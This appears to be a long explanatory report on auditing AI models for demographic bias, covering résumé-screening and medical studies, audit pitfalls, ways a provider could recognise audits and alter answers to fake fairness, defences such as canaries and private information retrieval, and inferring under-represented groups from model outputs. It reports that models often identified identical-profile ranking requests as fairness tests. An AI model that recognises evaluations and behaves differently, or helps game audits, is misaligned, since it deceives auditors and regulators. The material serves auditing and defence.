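Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar they are. They put names on more than 500 résumés, selected the 10% most similar to each job description, and checked whether each group appeared equally often. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names had an advantage over Black men's names in every comparison.

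These percentages measure how often a gap was statistically significant, so a small gap counts as much as a large one. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses the same data to show how severe the consequences would be.

The choice of names also mattered. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, roughly matching the two groups' shares of the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in only 22.2%. The first set better resembles a real applicant pool, while the second is better for separating the effect of race from that of name familiarity. However, the rarer White names in the second set included Wilbert and Bennie, which may also suggest an older applicant.

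In 2024 Bloomberg asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rank candidates for several jobs. According to Wilson and Caliskan's summary, Black women ranked first for software engineering in only 11% of tests, and Hispanic women were twice as likely as men to rank first for human resources jobs. If each test included one candidate from each of eight groups, Black women would rank first 12.5% of the time by chance.

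| Study | Models | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | 11 chat models | Score one application | Average difference in score | Slightly favours women and minorities |
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Match résumés to a job description | Share of tests with a significant gap | Mostly favours White and male names |
| Bloomberg | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Rank several candidates | How often each group comes first | Depends on the job |
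| Gao and colleagues | 14 chat models | Answer yes or no | Difference in the rate of yes answers | GPT-3.5 favours White and male names, later models do not |

Embedding models do not go through the same post-training as chatbots, which could explain why Wilson and Caliskan's result differs from Gaebler and colleagues'. But model type cannot explain all the differences, because GPT-3.5 favoured minority applicants when it scored teachers and favoured White applicants when it answered yes or no. The two studies that tested GPT-3.5 may have used different releases, and they used different jobs, documents and prompts. An auditor should therefore copy the task that customers give the model, and limit the conclusion to that task.

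### What newer models show

Gao and colleagues tested 13 models released from 2024 onwards. Nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results are no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. None significantly favoured White names. Of the 12 newer models in the gender test, ten favoured women and two showed no clear gap. The table gives the gaps for five of the 14 models in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model favoured White or male names.

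| Model | Released | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models, but their evidence for the older generation comes from a single model. Gaebler and colleagues tested other models from 2023, such as Claude 2, and did not find a general preference for White applicants.

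The most recent comparison across several kinds of decision is Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). They gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, invented cases in hiring, lending and emergency medicine, changing only the names. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants on a five-point scale, about half the gap an earlier study found in decisions about charitable aid.

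Finding no gap is informative only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted known gaps in some of the rankings. Their analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 at 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. The results therefore rule out large effects of names in these tasks but not small ones.

Other cues can matter more than names. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models, most of them older, estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. On average, estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the men's versions, depending on the model and its assigned role. But the men's versions also contained words such as "decisive" where the women's had words such as "empathetic", so the pairs differed in more than gender.

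The researchers then used the same descriptive words in both versions of 300 résumés. The man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The descriptive words had an effect in every case.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, examined nearly one million résumé summaries written by four models. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same whatever the candidate's name, but the praise and criticism varied, mostly at the extremes. An auditor can look for such differences by comparing how often each group gets a very good or very bad assessment.

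### A medical audit, and differences that are justified

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, Nature Medicine, April 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases. The study presented each case in 32 versions that had the same clinical details but described a different kind of patient. It collected more than 1.7 million answers, about six per model for each version of each case.

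According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans significantly more often for patients with high incomes. The patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

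In medicine, different advice for different groups can be correct. A doctor has good reason to order a pregnancy test for a 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain, but not for a man with the same symptoms. Homelessness may justify admitting a patient who could otherwise recover at home. But a high income does not make a scan more useful. Higher rates of depression in a group might justify some extra mental health screening, but they would hardly explain a sixfold difference between patients with the same emergency. Omar and colleagues found no support in clinical reasoning or established guidelines for the differences.

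Before running a test like this, an auditor can ask doctors to mark the cases in which a patient's demographic group should change the advice. The auditor can then analyse those cases separately. The doctors should also give the right advice for at least a sample of cases. More treatment is not always better, so the patients for whom the model recommends more scans or procedures may be the ones getting worse advice.

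Vohra and Ravikiran found no such gaps in their emergency cases, but they tested newer models and signalled race and gender only through names, whereas Omar and colleagues stated the patient's group explicitly.

### Sources of misleading results

Keita and colleagues note that a name conveys education, income and citizenship as well as race or gender, and the title "Mrs." reveals that a woman is married. Using many names per group keeps one unusual name from skewing the result, but does not help if most names in a group suggest the same social class. An auditor can have people rate the names for class and age and then match the groups on those ratings, or add tests that state the person's group directly.

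Pairing can also fail without the auditor noticing. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's study, a scheduling error put Black names on weaker applications more often than White names. As a result, with one reworded prompt, the model appeared to rate Black applicants 0.32 points lower. When the researchers compared scores for the same applications, the effect of the new wording was only 0.01 points. An auditor can catch such errors by checking that every document appears equally often with each group's names.

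The prompt can also affect the result, so Gaebler and colleagues tested variations of theirs. They had GPT-4 reword it by translating it into another language and back. They also tried removing the interviews, moving the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, and telling the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination. GPT-3.5's preferences persisted under every variation.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues (2026) had six models assess 1,388 vehicle insurance claims. When the prompt included the claimant's name, GPT-4o estimated $128 to $288 more for people whose gender was unspecified. Without the name, that gap disappeared, and the model favoured non-binary claimants over men instead. None of the six models treated men and women significantly differently when the prompt contained all the available information, so an auditor who compared only men and women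 using that prompt would have missed these gaps.

When a model ranks several people at once, the order in which they are listed also affects the ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least as large as any they measured for race or gender. Auditors should rotate the order so that every group appears equally often in each position.

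Models can also give different answers to the same request. In Gaebler and colleagues' trial runs, an application's score varied by around 0.5 points. If that is the standard deviation of one score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.71, and the average difference over 801 pairs has a standard error of 0.025. A gap of 0.1 points would then be easy to detect. Repeating a request reduces this noise, but adding documents usually helps more, because it also tests whether the gap occurs in other applications. Many models have a "temperature" setting. Setting it to zero reduces randomness but does not always remove it, and customers may use a different setting.

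Some models sometimes fail to give a usable answer. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B gave none for 25.7% of the teaching applications, and the rate was 6.3 percentage points higher for Asian than for White applicants. If an auditor drops these cases without reporting them, readers cannot see that the model failed one group more often.

An unannounced model update during the test can create a gap if the auditor runs one group's applications before it and the other's after it. Sending both versions of each document close together, in random order, prevents this. Gaebler and colleagues also recorded the dated release of most models, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, so others can tell which versions they tested. Results may still not hold for the next release. Huang and colleagues found seven significant gaps in GPT-4o but only one in GPT-5, and recommend a new audit after every version change.

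A sudden change in the overall rate of favourable answers can be a sign of an update or another fault. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120b answered yes to 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same and the profiles were similar. They do not explain this difference, which is much larger than either gap they measured for that model.

Finally, a model may recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one profile under names from different racial groups, and the models ranked all four equally every time. When later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked the copies equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties do not prove that the models were masking a racial preference, but an auditor learns little when every comparison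 is a tie.

When the four profiles also differed in quality, the models mentioned fairness only 2% of the time, and they never mentioned it when they received a single profile. An auditor can therefore make the test less obvious to the models by sending one application per request or by mixing strong and weak candidates. Either approach also makes it harder for a company to spot the test and deliberately change the answers.

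## When the company can recognise the audit

In 2024, regulators in Japan who were worried about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram checked for them by searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on both services. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scams, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to internal company documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed this in a December 2025 story based on the documents, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

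Within a few months, Meta's staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and on the last four days they found none. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing. Japan did not introduce the compulsory advertiser identity checks that Meta had feared, although the documents do not prove that the cleaner search results were the reason. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries to "mimic what regulators may search for".

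Meta replied that this was not misleading, because it removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Users were better off without those ads, but the regulators were using the searches to judge how common scams were overall, and the results no longer showed that. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta's failure to protect users from scam ads breaks the Digital Services Act. Smalley's *European Commission: Meta likely broke the law by allowing scam ads* (2026) describes a case about how Meta assessed and reduced the risk, not about its searches.

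A company that sells an AI model also sees what auditors ask. It could go further than Meta did and give auditors fairer answers than it gives customers, without changing the product. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites no proven case of this in a fairness audit, but it does mention a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

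### How few answers a company has to change

To fake a small demographic parity gap, a company only needs to know which group each test case belongs to, and it can often guess that from a name or photograph. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, therefore call demographic parity the easiest fairness measure to manipulate. They also point out that the best tools for faking fairness are the methods developers use to make models fairer. A dishonest company applies these methods to the auditor's cases instead of the training data.

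Let d be the gap that honest answers would show, ε the largest gap the auditor accepts, and n_min the number of test cases from the smaller group. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues proved that the company must change at least

(|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up to a whole number. One changed answer moves a group's approval rate by 1 divided by the size of the group, so changes in the smaller group have the most effect.

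Suppose an auditor tests 200 people from each of two groups and accepts a gap of 5 percentage points between their approval rates. The model approves 120 people in group A and 90 in group B, a true gap of 15 points. The company can hide the excess 10 points by turning 20 of group B's refusals into approvals, or two for each point. If only 40 of the 400 people had come from group B, with the same approval rates, four changes would have been enough, so it helps to test equal numbers from each group.

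The example with two changes makes manipulation look more worrying than it is, because a single point is well within the chance variation in an audit of this size. A company gains more by hiding a large gap, but altering more answers to do so makes it easier to catch.

One way to catch it is to include some queries for which the auditor already knows what the model tells ordinary customers. Godinot and colleagues call these queries canaries. Let n be the number of queries in the audit, m the number of altered answers, k the number of canaries, and q the probability that the company cannot tell a canary from the other queries. The chance that it alters at least one canary, and so gives itself away, is

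1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

Suppose the company can never recognise a canary, so q = 1. If an audit of 400 queries includes 50 canaries and the company alters two answers, the auditor has a 1 − 0.995^50 = 22% chance of catching at least one alteration. If the company alters 20 answers, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95^50 = 92%. That 92% falls to 72% if the company recognises half of the canaries and leaves their answers unaltered.

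The auditor can prepare canaries by sending the same queries from an ordinary customer's account, although a company that keeps old queries might notice the repeats. Godinot and colleagues also suggest having people label the canaries, but this gives weaker evidence because the labels show what the model should have answered, and an honest model sometimes gets it wrong. An honest model may also answer the same request differently each time. The auditor then has to measure how often two ordinary accounts get different answers, and check whether the audit's answers differ from customers' more often than that.

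### Checking the answers against private labels

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues propose a defence for auditors who know the right answers but don't know what the company tells its customers. The auditor first collects test cases and their correct answers from independent sources, and keeps the answers secret. The auditor then decides what error rate to expect from a competent model, for instance from the best existing models for the task. Next, the auditor sends the cases to the company and calculates the error rate and the gap between groups. If the gap is small but the error rate is higher than expected, the company may have altered its answers, because evening out the groups often means replacing right answers with wrong ones.

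This check works only if the company does not know the auditor's labels. The researchers proved that a company that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always choose answers that seem both fair and honest. A public benchmark is therefore useless for this check. The check also fails when the auditor's labels show no gap between the groups, because evening out the model's answers between the groups then moves them no further from the labels.

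The researchers tried the defence on models that predict features of celebrities' faces, such as whether a person is smiling, and on models that use census data to predict whether people in Minnesota have a job. Acting as the dishonest company, they used four standard methods for making models fairer. These methods could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, almost all of the original disparity.

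They then calculated how much of the gap the company could hide while keeping its error rate below the auditor's threshold, in audits of 100 to 5,000 cases. For smiles, the amount fell to zero as the audit grew. In the other three settings, the company could hide part of the gap even in the largest audits.

Smiles are easy to recognise, so models trained for that task have similar error rates and the auditor can set a strict threshold. Error rates vary more on harder tasks, which makes cheating harder to detect. Suppose the model in the lending example gets 40 of the 400 cases wrong, and 15 of the company's 20 alterations make a right answer wrong while the other five correct a mistake. The error rate rises from 10% to 12.5%, but a mediocre model could have the same error rate without any cheating. For the same reason, a high error rate justifies further investigation but does not prove that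 the company cheated.

The company only has to answer the queries, so any outsider with good private labels can use this method.

### Hiding the real audit in a larger one

Godinot and colleagues' main defence prevents the company from learning which of its answers the auditor will use. It relies on private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for looking up a record in someone else's database without revealing which record it is. The following example illustrates the procedure with invented numbers.

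1. The auditor and the company agree on a set of 2,000 candidate cases.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and stores the answers in a database. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the database, which lets the auditor check later that no answer has changed.
3. The auditor secretly picks 400 of the cases at random.
4. To look up an answer, the auditor sends a list of encrypted numbers, which are all 0 except for a 1 at the position of the chosen case. The company multiplies each stored answer by the number at its position and adds up the results, all without decrypting anything. The zeros cancel every answer except the chosen one.
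5. The auditor decrypts each result and calculates the gap from the 400 answers.

In the researchers' measurements, a lookup took about a millisecond in a database large enough for a million yes-or-no answers.

A dishonest company now has to make the whole candidate set look fair. If the 2,000 cases are evenly split between the groups, reducing a gap of 15 points to 5 takes 100 changes instead of 20. The company is still altering 5% of the answers, and the chance of altering a canary depends on that percentage, so the extra changes alone do not make the company easier to catch.

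But the company can no longer be sure of passing. If the gap among all 2,000 cases is exactly 5 points, a random 400 of them will show a larger gap about half the time. To be safer, the company has to close more of the gap. Closing it completely takes 150 changes, or 7.5% of the answers, which raises the chance that 50 unrecognised canaries would expose the company from 92% to 98%.

Honest companies also face this uncertainty. Even if a model had no gap across the 2,000 cases, about a quarter of such audits would measure a gap of more than 5 points. A regulator would need a larger sample or a rule that allows for chance.

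Godinot and colleagues used real data on credit card defaults, reoffending and hateful Twitter posts to simulate a company that wants to hide half of its gap. The hidden audit used half of the candidate cases. The table shows four of their seven comparisons, with 50 canaries and a 20% chance that the company recognises each one.

| Data and groups compared | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, hidden audit | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden audit |
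|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS), by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), by gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hateful posts, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance of detection often nearly doubled, but this depends on how much risk the company will take. In the ordinary audit the company hides only half of its gap, but in the hidden audit it closes essentially the whole gap to protect itself against an unlucky sample. A bolder company would alter fewer answers. The method barely helped with the hateful posts, where the smaller language group made up only 8% of the cases and the original gap was under one percentage point.

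Private information retrieval also does not prove that the stored answers come from the model that customers use. A company could run a fairer model on all 2,000 candidates and keep its usual model for everyone else. The auditor would still need canaries to detect this.

The company has to label the candidate cases and run the cryptographic software, so Godinot and colleagues assume a regulator with the power to require this. They also consider letting the auditor send encrypted queries directly to the model, which would remove the need for a shared list of candidates. But encrypted queries are much slower and often require changes to the model.

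### Whether a company can spot an audit

Researchers disagree about how easily companies can recognise an audit. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that the company receives all the auditor's queries at once and recognises every one. Godinot and colleagues write that regulators' audits are typically declared or easily detected.

Juarez and colleagues, who infer the make-up of a model's training data from its answers, argue that a company cannot reliably detect an audit in progress. Their method does not need an unusually large number of queries. They also expect other customers to send similar queries, because theirs come from a public reference population.

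Much of the disagreement arises because researchers study different auditors. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues say that regulators must currently notify companies before an audit, so the company knows when to expect the queries. A newspaper using an ordinary paid account gives no warning.

Juarez and colleagues did not test their claim, and it holds only if the auditor's queries look like those of real customers. One of their own experiments used a reference population split evenly between White and Asian patients, which few hospitals would send. Many other audits would be easier to recognise, because an ordinary customer is unlikely to submit the portraits of 1,270 members of parliament or the same résumé under eight names. In Vohra and Ravikiran's experiments, the models' output usually described a request to rank four identical profiles as a fairness test, so a company could probably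 use a model to flag such requests.

A company can cheat without identifying every query correctly. If it is unsure, it can treat any suspicious query as part of an audit, but then some real customers also get the fairer answers meant for the auditor. The more closely an audit resembles ordinary use, the more customers the company has to treat fairly to pass it.

### What journalists and regulators can do

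Journalists should generally finish collecting data before they ask the company for comment. Until then, they can make the test less conspicuous by spreading unpublished test cases over several days. A few colleagues can send some of the same cases from their own accounts to help show whether the company is treating the journalists' test accounts differently. This avoids the contractual risk of fake accounts. When the right answers are known, keeping the labels private provides a second check.

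After the company replies, the journalists can repeat part of the test. If the gap has disappeared, they should also try cases the company has never seen. A gap in the new cases suggests that the company corrected the answers to the old ones without fixing the product.

A regulator that has to announce its audit can first buy the product as an ordinary customer, if the law allows, and use the answers it gets as canaries to compare with those given during the audit. Otherwise, it might use answers that journalists or researchers collected without announcing themselves. Both sets of answers have to come from the same version of the model. A regulator with enough legal power can also require private information retrieval, preferably with large groups of equal size.

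One audit cannot show what the company does afterwards, so Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues recommend developing continuous or adaptive audits. Regulators can also look for evidence that does not depend on queries the company can see. In Japan, they could have asked volunteers to record the scam ads in their own feeds, including ads the usual keyword searches would have missed.

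## Inferring under-representation in the training data of a classifier

If a model makes more errors on one demographic group, the company can say that the task is harder for that group. This explanation is less convincing if an auditor can show that the company left the group out of its training data.

Juarez and colleagues designed a way to look for this evidence using only a model's answers. They adapted property inference, which works out a fact about a whole training set, such as its share of women, from the trained model's behaviour. Security researchers developed it as an attack on confidential data. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk in most cases, because it reveals a general property of the data and nothing about a particular person. That makes it easier to justify as an auditing tool.

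The method usually worked when a group that should have made up half of the data was missing completely. It was little better than guessing when the group still made up 30%. Juarez and colleagues tested it only on models they had trained themselves.

### Scarce groups and error gaps

A classifier can perform worse on a group than on others even when that group is well represented in its training data, and it can perform as well on a group left out of the data as on any other.

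Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed the disadvantaged group from the training data in eight tests and evaluated the models on both groups. In separate runs, they kept the group but changed a fifth of its positive labels to negative. The table shows the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, for six of the eight tests. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the original data.

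| Task and groups | Original data | Group removed | Labels corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 8 | 21* | 21* |
| Income, by marital status | 36 | 29* | 43* |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 6* | 9* |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 9 | 11 | 16* |
| Reoffending, by race | 17 | 16 | 21 |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Removing the group from the training data significantly widened the performance gap in only two of the eight tests, and narrowed it in one. If the same signs predict the answer in both groups, a model can learn them from one group and apply them to the other.

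Corrupted labels widened the gap significantly in four tests, even though the group was fully represented. Labels can be corrupted in practice when doctors under-diagnose a group, because some sick people are then recorded as healthy. A model trained on those records learns to repeat the mistake. Adding more people with bad labels may not help. In six of the eight tests, the gap was smaller when the group was absent from the training data than when it was included with a fifth of the positive labels corrupted, although most of these differences were within the range of chance.

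Excluding a group from the training data can even narrow the performance gap. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reports that removing women's faces from a face detector's training data reduced the gap between the sexes but also made the detector worse at finding women. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) found that models trained on both sexes tended to do better for men, whatever the share of women in the training data.

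Balanced data can still help. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) describes a model trained on a balanced set of faces. Its true positive rates were more even across racial groups than those of models trained on two popular collections, but its overall accuracy was slightly lower.

### The audit as a game

Juarez and colleagues define the auditor's task as a game against the company.

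1. The company secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the company draws n training examples from the reference population. If it lands tails, it draws them from some other population.
2. The company trains a model on these examples.
3. The auditor can send the model inputs and see its answers. The auditor also knows the reference population, the learning algorithm and n, but not what the other population is.
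4. The auditor wins by saying correctly how the coin landed.

The method looks for one kind of difference between the two populations, which they call a group distribution shift. Let X be the inputs, Y the correct answer and Z the person's group. In a group shift,

P(X, Y | Z) is the same in both populations, but P(Z) is different.

In a group shift, only the groups' shares of the data change, and the people within each group remain typical of it. Suppose a hospital's data should be half White and half Asian. If the hospital samples randomly within each group but takes 90 White patients for every 10 Asian patients, that is a group shift. If it takes equal numbers but draws all the Asian patients from a clinic for the elderly, that is not a group shift, because the shares are right but the Asian patients are not typical of their group.

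Real cases will often combine the two. Juarez and colleagues give the example of a lender whose data collection overlooks poor neighbourhoods, where racial minorities disproportionately live. This lowers minorities' share of the data, but the minority applicants who remain are also likely to be richer than average, so the example does not quite fit the definition.

### Why a model's answers reveal who was in the data

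Juarez and colleagues base their explanation on overfitting, which means that a model is more accurate on its training examples, and on cases very like them, than on other cases. Let a be the model's accuracy on cases close to a training example and b its accuracy on all other cases. Let f be the share of a group's test cases that are close to one of the audited model's training examples, and g the same share for a model trained on balanced data.

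Now suppose that someone receives one answer, which is equally likely to come from either model, and guesses "audited model" if the answer is right and "balanced model" if it is wrong. The probability of guessing correctly is

½ + ½(a − b)(f − g).

Suppose a model is always right close to its training examples and right 80% of the time elsewhere. The company trained it mostly on group A, so f is 70% for group A and 30% for group B, while g is 50% for both. The guesser is then right 52% of the time for group A and 48% of the time for group B. Its success rate over both groups together is 50%, the same as chance, so the auditor has to look at the groups separately.

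The audited model is right 94% of the time for group A and 86% for group B, while the balanced model is right 90% of the time for both. These four-point differences between the models are hard to see in a few answers but would be clear in averages over 1,000 cases from each group.

The difference disappears if the groups are very similar, because group A's training examples then also lie close to group B's cases. In that case the audit has little to detect, but excluding group B from the training data also does little harm to accuracy.

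*Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent et al., 2022) shows that a model can leak the make-up of its training data through the relationship it learns between inputs and answers, as well as through overfitting. Suppose that 90% of group A's applicants with a short credit history repay their loans but only 60% of group B's do, that short histories are equally common in both groups, and that the model does not see anyone's group. After training on equal numbers from each group, a perfect model would predict a 75% chance of repayment for an applicant with a short history. If group A made up 90% of the data, it would predict 87%. The two models differ even though neither has memorised anyone. A third source of leakage is a type of model that does not suit the data. For instance, a straight line fitted to a curve will be most accurate where most of the examples are.

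Juarez and colleagues' own results suggest that overfitting is only part of the explanation. They used census data to train models with seven learning algorithms, and trained each audited model only on men. The audit worked best on gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, although that model was no more accurate on its training data (79.7%) than on new data (80.5%). The audit worked much less well on a random forest that fitted its training data almost perfectly (99.9% accuracy, against 80.9% on new data).

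### The procedure

The auditor cannot see what the company's model would have been like with balanced data, but can train an imitation, called a shadow model. The auditor trains the shadow model on data of known make-up, using the company's learning algorithm, and compares it with the model under audit. The audit has seven steps.

1. Collect examples from the reference population, with the correct answer and the group for each person.
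2. Train a shadow model on some of them.
3. Send other examples to both the audited model and the shadow model, and calculate each model's average accuracy on one batch of examples after another.
4. Train a simple classifier to tell from a batch's average whether it came from the audited model or the shadow model.
5. Test this classifier on new batches from each group, and subtract its accuracy on one group from its accuracy on the other.
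6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times with a stand-in for the audited model, which the auditor has trained on data from the reference population. These are the control runs.
7. Find the 90th percentile of the differences from the control runs. If the difference for the audited model is larger, report a shift.

The auditor suspects a group shift only when the classifier in step 5 is much more accurate on one group than on the other. If it easily recognises the audited model in both groups, the two models differ in some general way, such as the quality of the photographs they learned from. High accuracy by itself is therefore not a sign of under-representation.

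The control runs are necessary because two models trained on samples of the same population can differ by chance in how they treat groups. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) retrained models on different small samples and found that, for many datasets and types of model, the gap in selection rates varied much more than accuracy did.

The threshold is designed to give a false alarm for 10% of models whose data match the reference population. Juarez and colleagues used 50 control runs for the face and medical tests and 100 for the census test. With 50 control runs, only about five lie above the threshold, so the real false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%. An auditor who plans to accuse a company should use several hundred control runs.

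Using a more complex classifier that took the inputs as well as the answers did not noticeably improve the results, and neither did training several shadow models per run.

### What the method detected

The main metric is the AUC, the chance that the test gives a randomly chosen skewed model a higher score than a randomly chosen balanced one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. The table shows the results when a group that should have made up about half of the training data was missing completely. The last column is for a simple audit that uses only the error gap.

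| Task and dataset | Missing group | AUC of the method | Skewed models detected at the threshold | AUC of the error gap alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from a photograph (UTKFace) | Non-White people | 79.7% | 64% | 99.6% |
| Sex from a photograph (CelebA) | Older people | 100.0% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Dose of the blood thinner warfarin | Asian patients | 100.0% | 100% | 100.0% |
| Income (Californian census data) | Women | 99.2% | 98% | 61.0% |

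Few companies will have left half of the population out of their training data entirely, so Juarez and colleagues repeated two of the tests with some of the missing group added back.

| Group's share of the training data | Income: AUC | Income: detected | Warfarin: AUC | Warfarin: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 80% | 92% | 82% |
| 20% | 71% | 41% | 63% | 38% |
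| 30% | 59% | 24% | 58% | 24% |
| 40% | 50% | 15% | 49% | 12% |

When women made up 20% of the income data instead of 50%, the audit missed the shortage more than half the time. At 40%, its detection rate was close to its 10% false-alarm rate. A positive result therefore suggests a severe shortage, but a negative result does not show that the data were balanced.

The error gap alone was the better test on UTKFace. The models trained only on White faces were right for 85% of White people and 79% of others, and this gap nearly always identified them. The test failed badly on income, where models trained only on men were almost as accurate for women (78.7%) as for men (79.0%). Once women made up 10% or more of the data, the models were more accurate for women than for men, and the test's AUC fell to 11% and then to nearly zero.

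This comparison probably makes the error gap look less useful than it is. A model trained on 40% women is almost balanced, so an auditor who compared its gap with those of balanced control models should get an AUC near 50%. A score near zero suggests that the simple audit tested for a gap in men's favour instead. As the share of women rose from 0% to 40%, men's average accuracy minus women's fell steadily from 0.3 points to −1.3, −2.8, −3.5 and −4.3, and an auditor could use that trend. If the two accuracies vary independently from run to run, the gap would separate models trained on 10% women from models trained on 40% with an AUC of about 98%. This figure is a rough calculation from averages, not an experimental result, but an auditor who has already trained control models can easily make the comparison.

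In the warfarin test, the models were not always less accurate for an under-represented group. When Asian patients made up 20% of the data, the models' average squared error was slightly lower for them (1.12) than for White patients (1.21). The audit still detected under-representation in the training data of 38% of these models, well above the false-alarm rate.

Juarez and colleagues also checked whether the audit would mistake a different problem with the data for under-representation. They kept the numbers of young and old faces equal but took the faces from two collections instead of one. The audit flagged 8% of these models, about what chance would produce. This check changed the data for both age groups, so the audit could still wrongly flag a model when a problem other than under-representation affects only one group.

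### The chance that a positive finding is true

The detection rate is the chance of an alarm if the training data are skewed. A reader of the published audit needs to know how likely the data are to be skewed if there is an alarm, which also depends on how common skewed training data are. Juarez and colleagues did not try to estimate how common they are.

Suppose that an auditor could test 1,000 products and that 200 of them have training data as skewed as the warfarin data with 10% Asian patients. The audit would detect 82% of those, or 164. It would also raise a false alarm for 10% of the other 800, or 80. Only 164 of the 244 alarms, or 67%, would be correct. With p for the share of products that have skewed data, the general formula is

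0.82p / [0.82p + 0.10(1 − p)].

If only 5% of products had skewed training data, the share of alarms that are correct would fall to 30%. If 20% of products had skewed data but the group made up 20% of that data instead of 10%, the audit would detect only 38% of those products, and 49% of alarms would be correct.

Other evidence can raise these odds before the audit starts, such as a statement by the company that it collected its data where few members of the group live. As with error gaps, an auditor who tests many groups has to correct for the number of comparisons. Repeating the audit of the same model with new shadow models helps less than it seems, because a model trained on balanced data that happens to look unbalanced will still look that way in the repeat audits.

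### A test that uses confidence scores

*Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) cites Juarez and colleagues' method but does not rerun it. It presents another test, which needs more information. The auditor trains one set of shadow models on balanced data and another on a suspected mix, such as 20% women, then checks which set's confidence scores are closer to the product's. To do this, the auditor takes every pair of shadow models, one from each set, and counts a vote for the model whose scores have the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the product's, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

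On both US census data and celebrity photographs, this test distinguished models trained on 50% women from models trained on 20% women with about 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are not directly comparable with an AUC, but they suggest that auditors can detect less extreme shortages if they have a specific mix in mind and the product returns confidence scores. The test still works when the product returns only its answer, but average accuracy across a range of mixes fell from 82.5% to 77.3% on the census data and from 85.3% to 77.8% on the photographs.

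More shadow models also help. On the census data, average accuracy was 73% with five shadow models of each kind, 82.5% with 50 and 90% with 400.

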